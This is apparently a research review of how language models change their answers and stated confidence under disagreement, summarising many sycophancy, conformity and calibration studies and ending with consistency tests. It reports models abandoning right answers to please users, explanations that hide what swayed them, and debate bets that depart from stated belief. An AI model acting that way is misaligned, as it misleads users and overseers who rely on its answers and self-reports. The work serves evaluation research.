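Gemma had two biases. Seeing its own answer made it 21 points more confident without any new evidence, and opposing advice lowered its confidence far too much. The second bias was clearest when the answer was hidden. Gemma's confidence then fell 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required after opposing advice, but rose only 1.10 times as much as required after agreeing advice. Both figures are relative to the correct change, so the natural difference between rises and falls doesn't explain the gap. In the example above, a fall 2.58 times the correct size would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch to A.

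When Gemma's earlier answer stayed visible, as it does in an ordinary chat, the two biases had opposite effects on its confidence, and it ended up slightly too confident after opposing advice. After the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing its own answer, Gemma still reacted to the advice twice as strongly as it should have. A model can therefore seem to respond sensibly to disagreement because one error offsets another.

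The benchmark assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to Gemma's. But the prompt described the adviser as trained on exactly the same data, so the two would probably often get the same questions wrong. When Gemma's confidence in an answer exceeded the adviser's accuracy, opposing advice would then be weaker evidence against that answer, so Gemma probably overreacted by more than the figures suggest.

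GPT-4o showed the same two biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers could not measure its confidence because they did not have its token probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and colleagues, who published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, report that the biases extend from simple factual questions to reasoning tasks.

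All these confidence figures are token probabilities that the researchers adjusted by temperature scaling. Gemma never stated a number, so the results do not by themselves show how stated confidence responds to disagreement. If stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* argues, a challenge could lower stated confidence much more than token probability, or the reverse.

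### A user's opinion and someone else's

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate sycophancy from a reasonable response to someone's opinion. Models estimated the probability that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that behaviour would be acceptable in a particular country. They did this for each case under three prompts. One contained no opinion, one added that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and one added that the user believed it.

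If an opinion is useful evidence, it should move the model whether it comes from the user or the named person. Atwell and colleagues count as sycophancy only how much further the model moves towards the opinion when it is the user's. They measured average changes in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The table converts these averages into the probability a model would reach if it started at 50%.

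| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

All six models gave the user's opinion more weight than a third party's, and each difference was statistically significant. The two Llama models followed the user but almost ignored the third party, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence. GPT-4o mini shifted ten points for the user and nearly as far for the third party, so at most about two of those points depended on who held the opinion. Without the third-party prompt, a researcher would have attributed all ten to sycophancy.

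The control isn't perfect. A user may know more about a situation than an unidentified person does, which would make it reasonable to give the user's opinion more weight. A user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it, so part of the models' shift toward the third party's opinion could also be sycophancy. The prompts also gave no information about either person's accuracy, so nobody can calculate how far the opinions should have moved the models.

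Atwell and colleagues calculated how far the evidence in each case, apart from any opinion in the prompt, should have moved the models' stated probabilities. Each model stated how likely the outcome was before seeing this evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it didn't. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate from these three numbers what the model's probability should have been after seeing the evidence, and compared the result with the probability it stated. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models updated poorly, with a typical error (the root mean square) ranging from about 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral.

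Adding the user's opinion changed this error by less than six points in either direction. Atwell and colleagues report that it increased the error when a model had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had reacted too little. This is mostly arithmetic, because they only looked at cases where the model then moved further towards the user's view, which necessarily increases the error if the model has already moved too far that way.

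They also trained Llama 3.2 1B on those of its own estimates that best fitted Bayes' rule. After training, the user's opinion moved the model only slightly more than a third party's did, largely because the model had begun to follow the third party as well. The training did not make it much harder to influence. Starting from 50%, it would go to 66% after a third party's opinion and 68% after the user's.

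In *BASIL*, the user gave an opinion before the model gave an estimate. The results therefore show that stated probabilities move towards a user's view, but not how much confidence a model loses when someone challenges an answer it has already given.

### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, with "You are wrong!". Neither reply gave a reason or suggested another answer. Both followed right and wrong answers alike, so they contained no information about which answers were mistaken, although the models could not know this.

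| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | "Are you sure?": wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | "You are wrong!": wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 7% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" and 71% after "You are wrong!". A contradiction is a stronger claim than a question, so it makes sense that it changed more answers, but 71% is too many. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, changing 54% of its right answers after the question and 23% after the contradiction. No plausible view of the evidence would justify this, which suggests GPT-5.2 had learned to treat the question as a request for a different answer. Gemini 3 Pro corrected more answers than it spoiled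 after "Are you sure?", so asking a model to reconsider can improve its accuracy.

The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 100, but in a third copy of the conversation, which contained no challenge. The results therefore show how often the models changed their answers after a challenge, but not how far their confidence fell or whether their reasoning changed.

The results also don't show that good calibration keeps a model from giving in when someone disagrees. Saadat and Nemzer added the stated confidence for each right answer, subtracted it for each wrong one, and averaged over the 200 answers. Gemini had the highest score, 69.0, which they interpret as good calibration. But Gemini had 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so it would have scored the same by stating 100 every time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about ten and eight points higher, respectively,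 than they would have by always stating 100. On average, they must therefore have been less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, yet they still gave up many of the right ones.

### Opposition from other models

Several people who disagree should count for more than one if they reached their views independently. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested how models respond to a group. A model rated a moral dilemma on a seven-point scale, read arguments from three copies of itself whose positions the researchers had assigned, and then rated the dilemma again. The researchers measured how much the probability the model gave its first rating changed, so this too is token-probability confidence.

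Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, became less confident in its first rating as more copies disagreed with it. The probability of that rating rose by 0.25 when all three copies agreed and by 0.18 when two did. It fell by 0.09 when only one agreed and by 0.36 when none did. Qwen 2.5 7B followed nearly the same pattern.

The test also included five stronger models: Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each became more confident in its first rating even when two of the three copies opposed it. When all three opposed the rating, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek still gained confidence, and GPT-4o and Qwen 3.7 Max lost a little. GPT-5.4 lost 0.38, about as much as the weak models, despite having gained confidence when only two copies opposed it.

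Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so there is no Bayesian figure to compare these changes with. But three of the stronger models gained more confidence when two copies disagreed with them and one agreed than when all three agreed. The number of copies on each side can't justify that, though their arguments might, if the agreeing copy's argument was persuasive or the other two were not.

Disagreement from another model does not always lower a model's stated confidence. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had Qwen3 32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size debate 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered and stated its confidence, and the other looked for flaws. If they disagreed, the first model could defend its answer or change it. Models that defended their answer did not become less confident, and those that changed it often became more confident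 in the new answer than they had been in the old one.

The defenders should have become less confident when their opponents disagreed. Before the debates, Qwen3 was right 84% of the time. If a model is 90% sure and an independent opponent with that accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 63% under Bayes' rule, before it considers the opponent's argument. If the argument is weak, the model could be justified in regaining some of that confidence, but hardly all of it every time.

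The instructions partly explain this. Vamosi and Forkert had told the first speaker to be more self-confident, because in early trials the models expressed self-doubt and took too long. Stated confidence never fell below 60% for either model. The comparison also includes only models that defended their answers. An objection that sharply lowered a model's confidence would usually have led it to change its answer, so the comparison leaves out the models that lost the most confidence. Disagreement could therefore still have lowered stated confidence in many of the other debates.

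Despite this stubbornness, the debates raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 78.0% to 87.5% and Qwen3's from 84.2% to 89.4%. Models conceded more often to opponents that stated higher confidence, although at the start both models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. It is unclear whether they responded to the stated number itself or to more forceful arguments.

### What predicts the size of the fall

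In most of the tests, models that were more confident before the challenge were less likely to switch answers, but the size of this effect varied. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, it went from nearly always switching to rarely switching over a narrow range of initial confidence. With an adviser of 70% accuracy, this change came at 96% confidence, although Bayes' rule would put it at 70%. When the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 50%, which made the advice worthless, the change still came at 77%.

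Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, found that three models of similar size differed greatly in how often they gave way to pressure despite high initial confidence. They measured initial confidence as the probability of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one, and then had either an authoritative user or a group of three agents support the wrong one. InternLM3 8B almost never gave way when this margin was above 0.6. Llama 3.1 8B still gave way to the user roughly 20% of the time at a margin of about 0.8. Qwen2.5 7B gave way to an insistent group more than 60% of the time even when its margin was close to 1, the maximum.

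Zhang and Chen explain this as a contest between social pressure and the model's knowledge, in which the stronger signal determines the answer. But they measure pressure by how much it raises the model's score for the wrong answer. If the score for the right answer stays the same, their rule means only that the model gives whichever answer ends up with the higher score. It doesn't explain why the same words raise the wrong answer's score more in one model than in another.

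The effect of a challenge should also depend on whether the challenger names another answer, at least when there are more than two options. Suppose a model is 80% sure of B and divides the other 20% equally among A, C and D. If an adviser with 70% accuracy says only that B is wrong, confidence in B should fall to 63% and confidence in each of the others should rise to 12%. If the adviser instead says the answer is A, and is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options when it errs, B should fall to 57% and A should rise to 33%. Confidence in B falls by a similar amount in both cases, but A becomes a serious alternative only when the adviser names it.

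By this reasoning, a model that changes its answer after "You are wrong!" needs to have found a better one by itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually hadn't. None of these experiments gave a model the same objection with and without a rival answer, so the effect of naming one is still untested. Wang and Koch varied how far the rival answer was from the model's own position on their moral scale. When someone argued for a position one or two points away, the models moved 30% to 50% of the distance on average, compared with 7% to 24% when the position was four or more points away. A small check with factual questions did not show the same pattern.

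Who gave an answer has some of the clearest effects. Gemma's reluctance to change a visible answer disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told it that the answer had come from another model. It then switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Simple copying doesn't explain the original reluctance. On the easy task of picking the even number from two, Gemma changed the shown answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced its right answer with the wrong one, and 8.8% of the time when they had left the right answer in place.

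*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar bias in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. The models were less overconfident when the prompt asking for their confidence presented their answer as the user's. This suggests a way to reduce overconfidence without retraining.

A false claim about what the model said earlier can trigger the same bias. Wang and Koch presented ratings that a model had not chosen as someone's previous answer. GPT-4o came to prefer the new rating to its own 91% of the time when the researchers attributed it to GPT-4o, 44% when they attributed it to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. Most of the effect depended on the word "your" in "your previous answer". Newer models were less susceptible. GPT-5.4 adopted the rating only 12% of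 the time when the researchers presented it as a memory of its own choice.

Capability is a less reliable guide to how readily a model changes its answer. In Wang and Koch's study, the two weaker models abandoned their first rating 91.5% of the time under unanimous opposition, compared with 41.5% for the five stronger ones. But most of the stronger models were also newer, so the difference could come from recent training methods. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, Llama 4 Scout was by far the least accurate model, yet after either challenge it gave up a smaller share of its right answers than GPT-5.2 did.

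How readily a single model changes its answer can depend on the setting. When Wang and Koch argued for moral positions at least four points from Claude Sonnet 4.5's own, the model did not adopt the suggested rating in any of 157 trials. But it gave up 93 of its 131 right answers in mathematics and reasoning when a user simply told it that it was wrong.

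## Whether the reasoning changes when the confidence does

When a user replies only "You are wrong!", the model has no new argument to consider. Its confidence may drop while its reasons for the answer stay the same. An observer can check this by comparing the model's stated confidence and written reasons before and after the challenge. Either can change or stay the same, so there are four possible results.

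| | Reasons hold | Reasons move |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence holds | Same argument, same number | New argument, same number |
| Confidence moves | Same argument, new number | New argument, new number |

Suppose the model in the Suez example, 90% sure of 1869, explains that digging began in 1859 and took ten years.

The model's reasoning and stated confidence may both stay the same when a user disagrees. For example, the user says, "I thought it was 1871," and the model replies, "Digging began in 1859 and took ten years, so it was 1869. I'm still 90% sure."

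The reasoning and the stated confidence may both change if the user attacks the argument. For example, the user might say, "Ten years was only the plan, and the work overran," and the model might reply, "Then I can't get the date that way. I still think it was 1869, but I'm only 60% sure."

A model may change its reasons but keep the same confidence. The user makes the same point about the plan, and the model replies, "Then I can't get the date that way. But the French empress attended the opening, and she lost her throne in 1870, so it can't have been 1871. I'm still 90% sure."

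The confidence may also drop while the reasons stay the same. The user says, "I thought it was 1871," and the model replies, "Digging began in 1859 and took ten years, so it was 1869. I'm 60% sure." This last case, a bare drop, is the hardest to interpret because a user who sees only the reply can't tell why the confidence fell. The model may have given some weight to the user's opinion, noticed a weakness it didn't mention, or lowered its number only because someone objected.

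The answer is 1869 in all four conversations. A flip is a separate event, so a study that records only flips can't place a model in the table. To identify a bare drop, researchers would have to record stated confidence and written reasons before and after a challenge. They would also have to show that neither would have changed in the same way without the challenge. None of the studies described here does all of this, but several come close.

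### A fall in confidence after agreement

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured four signals before and after a user's follow-up message: stated confidence, the likelihood of the answer (an average of its token probabilities), Kadavath and colleagues' P(True), and a probe fitted to predict whether first answers were right and then left unchanged. The main results come from Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, 59.5% of which it answered correctly at first. The table gives the average change in each signal, in percentage points.

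| User's follow-up | Stated confidence | Likelihood | P(True) | Probe | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −10 | +14 | +1 | +15 | 57.0% |
| Agrees and asks again | −10 | +14 | 0 | +15 | 56.5% |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | −17 | +2 | −26 | −3 | 44.5% |
| Objects and names the right answer | −15 | +9 | 0 | +17 | 84.5% |

Stated confidence fell by ten points even when the user said, "Yes, that's correct," which is, if anything, evidence for the answer. None of the other signals fell. Tran attributes the drop to the number of turns in the conversation. Another possible explanation is that a request to answer again implies that the first answer was wrong in some way, even when the user has just agreed with it.

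Tran also compared objections with and without a rival answer, which the earlier experiments had not done. A bare "I think that's wrong" lowered stated confidence by 16 points, and the model gave up 71 of its 119 right answers. An objection that named a wrong answer lowered stated confidence by almost the same amount, but the model gave up only 30. The drop in stated confidence was therefore a poor guide to how many right answers the model gave up. P(True) changed more selectively. After the objection that named a wrong answer, it fell by 85 points on the questions where the model switched from right to wrong, and by 17 points on those where it had been wrong all along.

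The drop in stated confidence carried some information, though. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after the user had argued for a wrong answer (AUROC 0.73) than before (0.56). It was also far too low throughout, averaging 28% before the objection and 10% after it.

The result may not generalize to other models. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell after all four messages on each of the six question sets Tran used. No other model family showed this pattern, and in Phi-4 stated confidence rose after all four messages. The signals still conflicted in the other models, but in different ways. The analysis was also exploratory. Tran had predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but in Qwen2.5-7B it fell.

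The model gave only short answers, so nobody can tell whether its reasons changed. The experiment does show that stated confidence can fall when the user has given the model no reason to doubt its answer.

### Changing an answer without hearing an argument

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured only flips, or changes of answer, but they separated two causes of flips that most studies combine. Five copies of GPT-4o answered difficult multiple-choice questions. Whenever the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three conditions, starting each time from its own first answer. In the first condition it reconsidered on its own, in the second it saw which options the other copies had chosen, and in the third it also saw their reasoning.

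The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same, 960 (29%) changed to another copy's answer once the model saw what the others had chosen. Hao and colleagues count only these 960 as conformity. Overall, answers changed 47% of the time after the model saw the others' choices, but more than half of those answers also changed when it reconsidered alone. Without testing that separately, they would have attributed far more influence to the other copies.

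The 960 changes resemble a bare drop in confidence, since the model had seen no argument against its answer. But it may have thought of a new argument by itself, and Hao and colleagues did not compare the reasoning it wrote before and after. More of the changes helped than hurt. The model went from wrong to right in 349 cases, from right to wrong in 295, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest.

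Another 487 answers stayed the same when the model reconsidered them and when it saw the others' choices, but changed when it also read their reasoning. These changes were slightly worse than those made after seeing only the choices, with 146 corrections and 166 new errors. The answers may have been harder to improve because they had already stayed the same twice, but the result suggests that a change of reasons is not a reliable sign of a good decision.

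How often a model changes its answer without being challenged also depends heavily on the model and the prompt. On the same kind of question, the rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 17% after an explicit request to reconsider. An experiment on confidence would need a similar control, because some of the drop in confidence after a challenge may come from being asked twice.

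### Reasons written beside the number

Two studies compared written reasons with stated confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debate public policy in pairs. After each of three speeches, a model stated its confidence by betting between 0 and 100 on its own victory, and explained the bet in a private note.

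Confidence rose during the debates. When different models faced each other, the average bet went from 73 after the opening speech to 83 after the last, even though each side had heard the other's arguments. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the bets matched the notes. Among notes that gave a number, 9% didn't match the bet in these debates, compared with 18% when models debated copies of themselves.

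The bets were private in both of those conditions. In a third condition, where copies debated each other and could see each other's bets, the rate was 20%. Making the bets visible therefore seems to have made little difference. One model wrote that the debate was very close, then decided to bet a little over 50 to "show how confident I am".

The betting rules encouraged such mismatches. The winner took the opponent's bet and the loser forfeited its own. Under rules like these, a debater's expected winnings change linearly with its own bet, so the best bet is always nothing or everything, even when the debater's confidence is 60. A bet that differs from the confidence in the note may therefore be strategic, and in some notes the debater explained it that way.

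The content of the reasoning may also affect stated confidence. When models were prompted to think about how their opponent could win, their average confidence rose by only 3 points during the debate, compared with 10 or 11 in most other conditions.

The second study comes closest to testing for bare drops. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave six models documents that each contradicted a fact, such as a person's occupation or the director of a film. The models wrote out their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered. Two of the models ran both with and without extended thinking. Half of the 200 questions were about famous subjects and half about obscure ones.

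Jeripity Venkata compared two prompts. In one, the model saw its earlier answer, and the user then reported finding a document that contradicted it. In the other, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge and treat the document as possibly wrong. In 71 cases, the model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured how similar the model's reasoning was under the two prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity in these cases was 0.78, compared with 0.82 when the model gave the same answer both times and 0.14 for unrelated questions.

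In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the claim that Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Both times it described him as a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It accepted the claim under the first prompt and rejected it under the second, with a confidence of 4 out of 5 each time.

However, the model's reasons did change slightly. When it accepted the claim, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician. That addition made the new conclusion possible, yet the two texts still had a similarity of 0.92. The measure mostly reflects shared subject matter, so a high score can't show that an argument stayed the same.

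The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning was noticeably less similar when its answers differed. It tended to cite specific facts under the first prompt and to state under the second that it had none. This comparison uses only 12 pairs.

Jeripity Venkata also reports that Claude's confidence ratings depended more on the wording of the instructions than on what Claude knew. This would fit the persona experiments, in which the assigned role changed stated confidence but hardly affected accuracy. Most models tended to follow the document more when they reported lower confidence. For Claude, the correlation across all prompts was close to zero (−0.02 without extended thinking). Jeripity Venkata attributes this to Claude often following documents confidently when told to use its own knowledge.

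That explanation is doubtful for the obscure questions, where Claude's correlation was −0.59 across the two prompts just described, even with the own-knowledge prompt included. Part of the difference probably comes from a third prompt, which told models to answer only from the document, so models were rating their confidence in the document. Including that prompt and the famous subjects also weakened GPT-4o's correlation, from −0.73 to −0.23.

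Still, the models gave no rating before they saw the document, so the study can show that similar reasoning accompanied different answers, but not that confidence dropped while the reasoning stayed the same.

### Reasons that bend with the answer

Other evidence suggests that models usually change their reasoning when they give in. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that can reason about images, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models read clocks, interpreted pathology slides, solved problems with diagrams and answered questions designed to expose stereotypes. After a model answered a question correctly, a user asserted a wrong answer.

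Three language models judged whether a model had conceded ground to the user in its reasoning and whether it had switched to the user's answer. The two nearly always went together. Their rates differed by an average of 1.4 percentage points when the user's claim came with the question and 0.8 points when it came after the model's first answer. On pathology slides, Claude Sonnet 4.6 conceded ground in its reasoning 96% of the time when the user challenged its first answer.

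The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this seems to contradict the near-identical reasoning that Jeripity Venkata found. A judge searching for concessions would probably notice the remark about a second Tsutomu Seki, which barely affected the similarity score. But the judges labelled the reasoning and the answer together, so seeing a changed answer could have made them more likely to find a concession in the reasoning. Human annotators agreed well with the judges' labels but could have had the same bias.

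Islam and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning affected the answer. They took cases in which a model had given in to every kind of pressure and replaced its reasoning with what it had written before the user objected. The objection remained in the prompt, and the model only had to give a final answer. It returned to the right answer in 79% of cases on math problems and 31% on pathology slides.

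On mathematics, then, the model's answer largely followed whatever reasoning was in its context. Some models may just have repeated the stated result, since a chain of thought often ends with one. On the slides, models often answered incorrectly despite correct reasoning, which is closer to a bare drop, except that it involves an answer rather than a number. Nobody measured stated confidence in either case.

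*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models give in because they lack reasons. A user pressed the same wrong answer for three turns, and the researchers counted how often the model had adopted it by the end. The tests included logic puzzles for which the researchers had calculated how many clues a solver must combine to refute the user's answer. Eight models with reasoning switched off adopted the answer 6% of the time when one clue was enough, and 48% of the time when it took 12 or 16.

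To distinguish models that abandoned a sound argument from those that deferred without one, Yang and colleagues checked whether each model could solve a puzzle before the user said anything. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they could rarely find the answer and 3.5% of the time when they usually could. Most of those that gave in therefore had no sound argument to abandon. If such a model becomes less confident under pressure, the drop may reflect that its first answer was close to a guess.

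When Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were retested at maximum reasoning, neither adopted the user's answer on the puzzles or systems of equations, in 548 conversations with Claude and 648 with Luna. The share of harder puzzles Luna solved before any pressure also rose from 24% to 98%. Reasoning seems to help by giving the model an argument to defend, because the benefit did not extend to every kind of question. When users pressed the models to endorse a personal decision, which has no correct answer, Luna agreed about 90% of the time with or without reasoning, while Claude's rate fell from 44% to 25% with reasoning.

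The zeros exclude conversations in which Claude ran out of its token allowance, which happened mainly on the largest problems. The researchers also counted a model as giving in only if it adopted the user's answer, not if it switched to a different wrong one. This may partly explain why flips were so much rarer than in Saadat and Nemzer's test, where the user proposed no alternative. Yang and colleagues did not ask the models for their confidence, which could have fallen even when the answer stayed the same.

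### Whether the audience matters

A model might also lower its confidence to please the user, without changing what it takes to be true. If so, it should behave differently when the user can't see its reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. Each prompt contained a question and a user's wrong answer. Some prompts told the model that the user would see its reply and might respond, while others told it that only an independent grader would see the reply.

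The user's claim moved the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. Separate checks showed that the models could identify who would see the reply and act on that when it mattered. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models treat the user's claim as information and give it too much weight.

The test doesn't rule out a learned habit of agreeing. If training has rewarded agreement often enough, a model may agree whether or not there is anyone to please. In both conditions, the model was also told that its score depended only on being correct, which could have suppressed any attempt to please. Like most of the studies described here, this one measured answers, so it would miss a model that gave both audiences the same answer but expressed less confidence to one of them.

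### When a bare drop is justified

A serious objection to treating a bare drop in confidence as a fault is that new evidence can justify lower confidence without changing the reasoning. Suppose two equally careful accountants add up the same column of figures and get different totals. Each checks her work and finds no mistake. Each should still become less sure of her total, because at least one of them is wrong and neither has reason to think it is the other. Her calculation hasn't changed, but she has new evidence about how well she calculated, which philosophers call higher-order evidence.

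The same is true of a model that learns that a reliable adviser disagrees. The Bayesian benchmark lowers the model's confidence based only on the adviser's accuracy, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in the model's argument. A model that refused to make such adjustments would lose the benefit of reliable advice. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models changed their answers to match a suggestion from a user and from a source described as trustworthy. The suggested answer was correct for half the questions. Claude Opus 5 followed the user only 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet.

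The objection shows that a bare drop can be reasonable, but not that every bare drop is. If the model is responding to higher-order evidence, its confidence should fall further when a more reliable source disagrees. The findings on this are mixed. Shapira and colleagues found that models were more likely to adopt a source's wrong answer when the prompt gave the source a better record. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Yet an unsupported claim moved them more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, Gemma gave way even to an adviser whose accuracy was no better than chance. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence dropped after the user agreed with it, which no view of the user's reliability could justify.

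How much a disagreement should count also depends on how well the model can check its answer. If one accountant adds the figures again by a different method and gets the same total, she can regain some confidence. Similarly, if a model has solved a puzzle clue by clue, a user who repeats a wrong answer without pointing to a clue gives it little reason for doubt. The user's disagreement should count for more when the model can only recall the answer, as with an obscure date.

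A model that lowers its confidence for a good reason can explain why. In the Suez conversation, it could reply, "I can't find a mistake, but you may have a source I don't." Its reasons for answering 1869 would be the same, but the user would know why its confidence had fallen. Without that explanation, the user couldn't tell whether the drop was reasonable.

### What unchanged wording can hide

The other objection is that written reasoning may leave out what produced the answer, so a model's internal state may have changed even if it writes the same reasons before and after a challenge.

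There is some direct evidence that a model's explanation can leave out part of its reasoning. Three of the configurations that Jeripity Venkata tested produced hidden thinking as well as an explanation for the user. In the pairs with opposite answers, the hidden thinking was less similar (0.71) than the explanations (0.79), so the explanations hid some of the difference. Nearly all of this gap came from 13 pairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no gap, but it had only seven pairs. Jeripity Venkata also cites tests by Yüksel and colleagues in which twelve reasoning models saw a hint that influenced their answers. The models acknowledged the hint 87.5% of the time in their thinking but only 28.6% in the reply.

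Hidden thinking is still text, and may omit things too. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues examined the internal processing of open models. They compared prompts with and without a user's mistaken opinion, and at each layer read off the answer the model would give if its processing stopped there. They describe two stages, in which the preferred answer shifts towards the user's in the late layers and the model's internal representations then diverge more deeply from those it forms without the opinion. Swapping activations between prompts supported the view that these changes help cause the sycophantic answer.

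This result can support either side. If the earlier layers process the question in much the same way with or without the user's opinion, a model could still know the answer and repeat the same facts while giving a different conclusion. But the later divergence means that its internal state as a whole changes. Wang and colleagues measured preferences between answers, without written reasoning or stated confidence, so their experiments can't show which of these changes would produce a bare drop.

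They also found that "I believe" influenced models more than "They believe", while users' claims of expertise had almost no effect. This weakens the comparison with the accountants, since a model that weighed the user's reliability should respond to such claims. The newer models that Shapira and colleagues tested did respond to a source's stated record, so models may have become better at weighing reliability, or they may treat a record as stronger evidence than a claim of expertise.

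Tran's probe of Qwen2.5-7B's internal state estimates whether the model's answer is right. On questions the model got wrong twice, this estimate rose by 32 points when the user merely asked again, even on questions Tran had not used to fit the probe. Over all 200 questions, stated confidence fell by 10 points after the same message. Someone who saw only the reply would see the same wrong answer with lower confidence, but not the rise in the probe's estimate. In four other models, the rise was weak or absent on new questions, or depended on the message.

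Looking inside a model may still not reveal why its confidence fell. Shapira and colleagues found a tiny set of weights in open models that supported sycophancy. After they removed these weights, the models deferred to users less and kept most of their other abilities, but became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. If the same weights help a model follow a mistaken user and accept a good correction, an observer can't tell from their activity which the model is doing.

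## How to test whether report, reasoning and behaviour agree

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test whether its stated confidence is stable, fits its other reports and predicts its behaviour. Some of these tests don't need an answer key. A model can pass any one of them for an uninteresting reason, so it is best to run several on the same questions.

### Asking again

The simplest test is to ask the model for its confidence again. The tester keeps the question and answer fixed, starts a new conversation each time, and changes the wording ("How sure are you?" or "What is the chance that this is right?") or the scale (a percentage, a digit from 0 to 9, a phrase). Each version needs several repeats because replies to the same prompt can vary.

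Suppose five replies to one wording are 90, 85, 90, 90 and 85, and five replies to another are 70, 75, 70, 70 and 75. Replies to the same wording differ by at most 5 points, but the two averages, 88 and 72, are 16 points apart, so the wording clearly matters. With only one reply to each, the tester couldn't have told the effect of the wording from chance.

The answer has to stay fixed because models readily change it when the context changes. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, compared models' answers during a game with their answers to the same questions in a plain test. Nearly 30% differed, although nothing in the game gave the models a reason to change them. If the model answers again each time, its confidence may change only because it is rating a different answer.

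Repeating a question can show that a model's stated confidence is unreliable, but a stable number can still be inaccurate. A model that always states 95% passes this test perfectly, however often it is wrong. *Position* warns more generally that a model can satisfy a measure of consistency in a useless way, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

### Asking about rival answers

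The Suez Canal opened in only one year, so the probabilities of all possible years must add up to 1. A tester can ask a model how likely it is that the canal opened in 1869, then ask about 1871 and 1867 in separate conversations. If the three probabilities add up to more than 1, at least one of them is too high, and the tester can tell this without knowing the right year.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example that a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They attribute this to suggestibility: a model that knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. When they had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in ten possible answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, its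 total confidence across the ten was higher on average for questions it had answered wrongly.

Their correction has the model generate its own rival answers, called distractors, and rate each one separately. If suggestibility inflates all the ratings by about the same factor, dividing by the total removes it:

corrected confidence = confidence in the answer ÷ max(1, confidence in the answer + weighted confidence in the rivals)

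The weights prevent double counting. A rival counts for less if it repeats another rival or doesn't contradict the model's answer, which a small separate language model judges. Here is an invented example:

| Claim | Stated confidence | Weight | Contribution |
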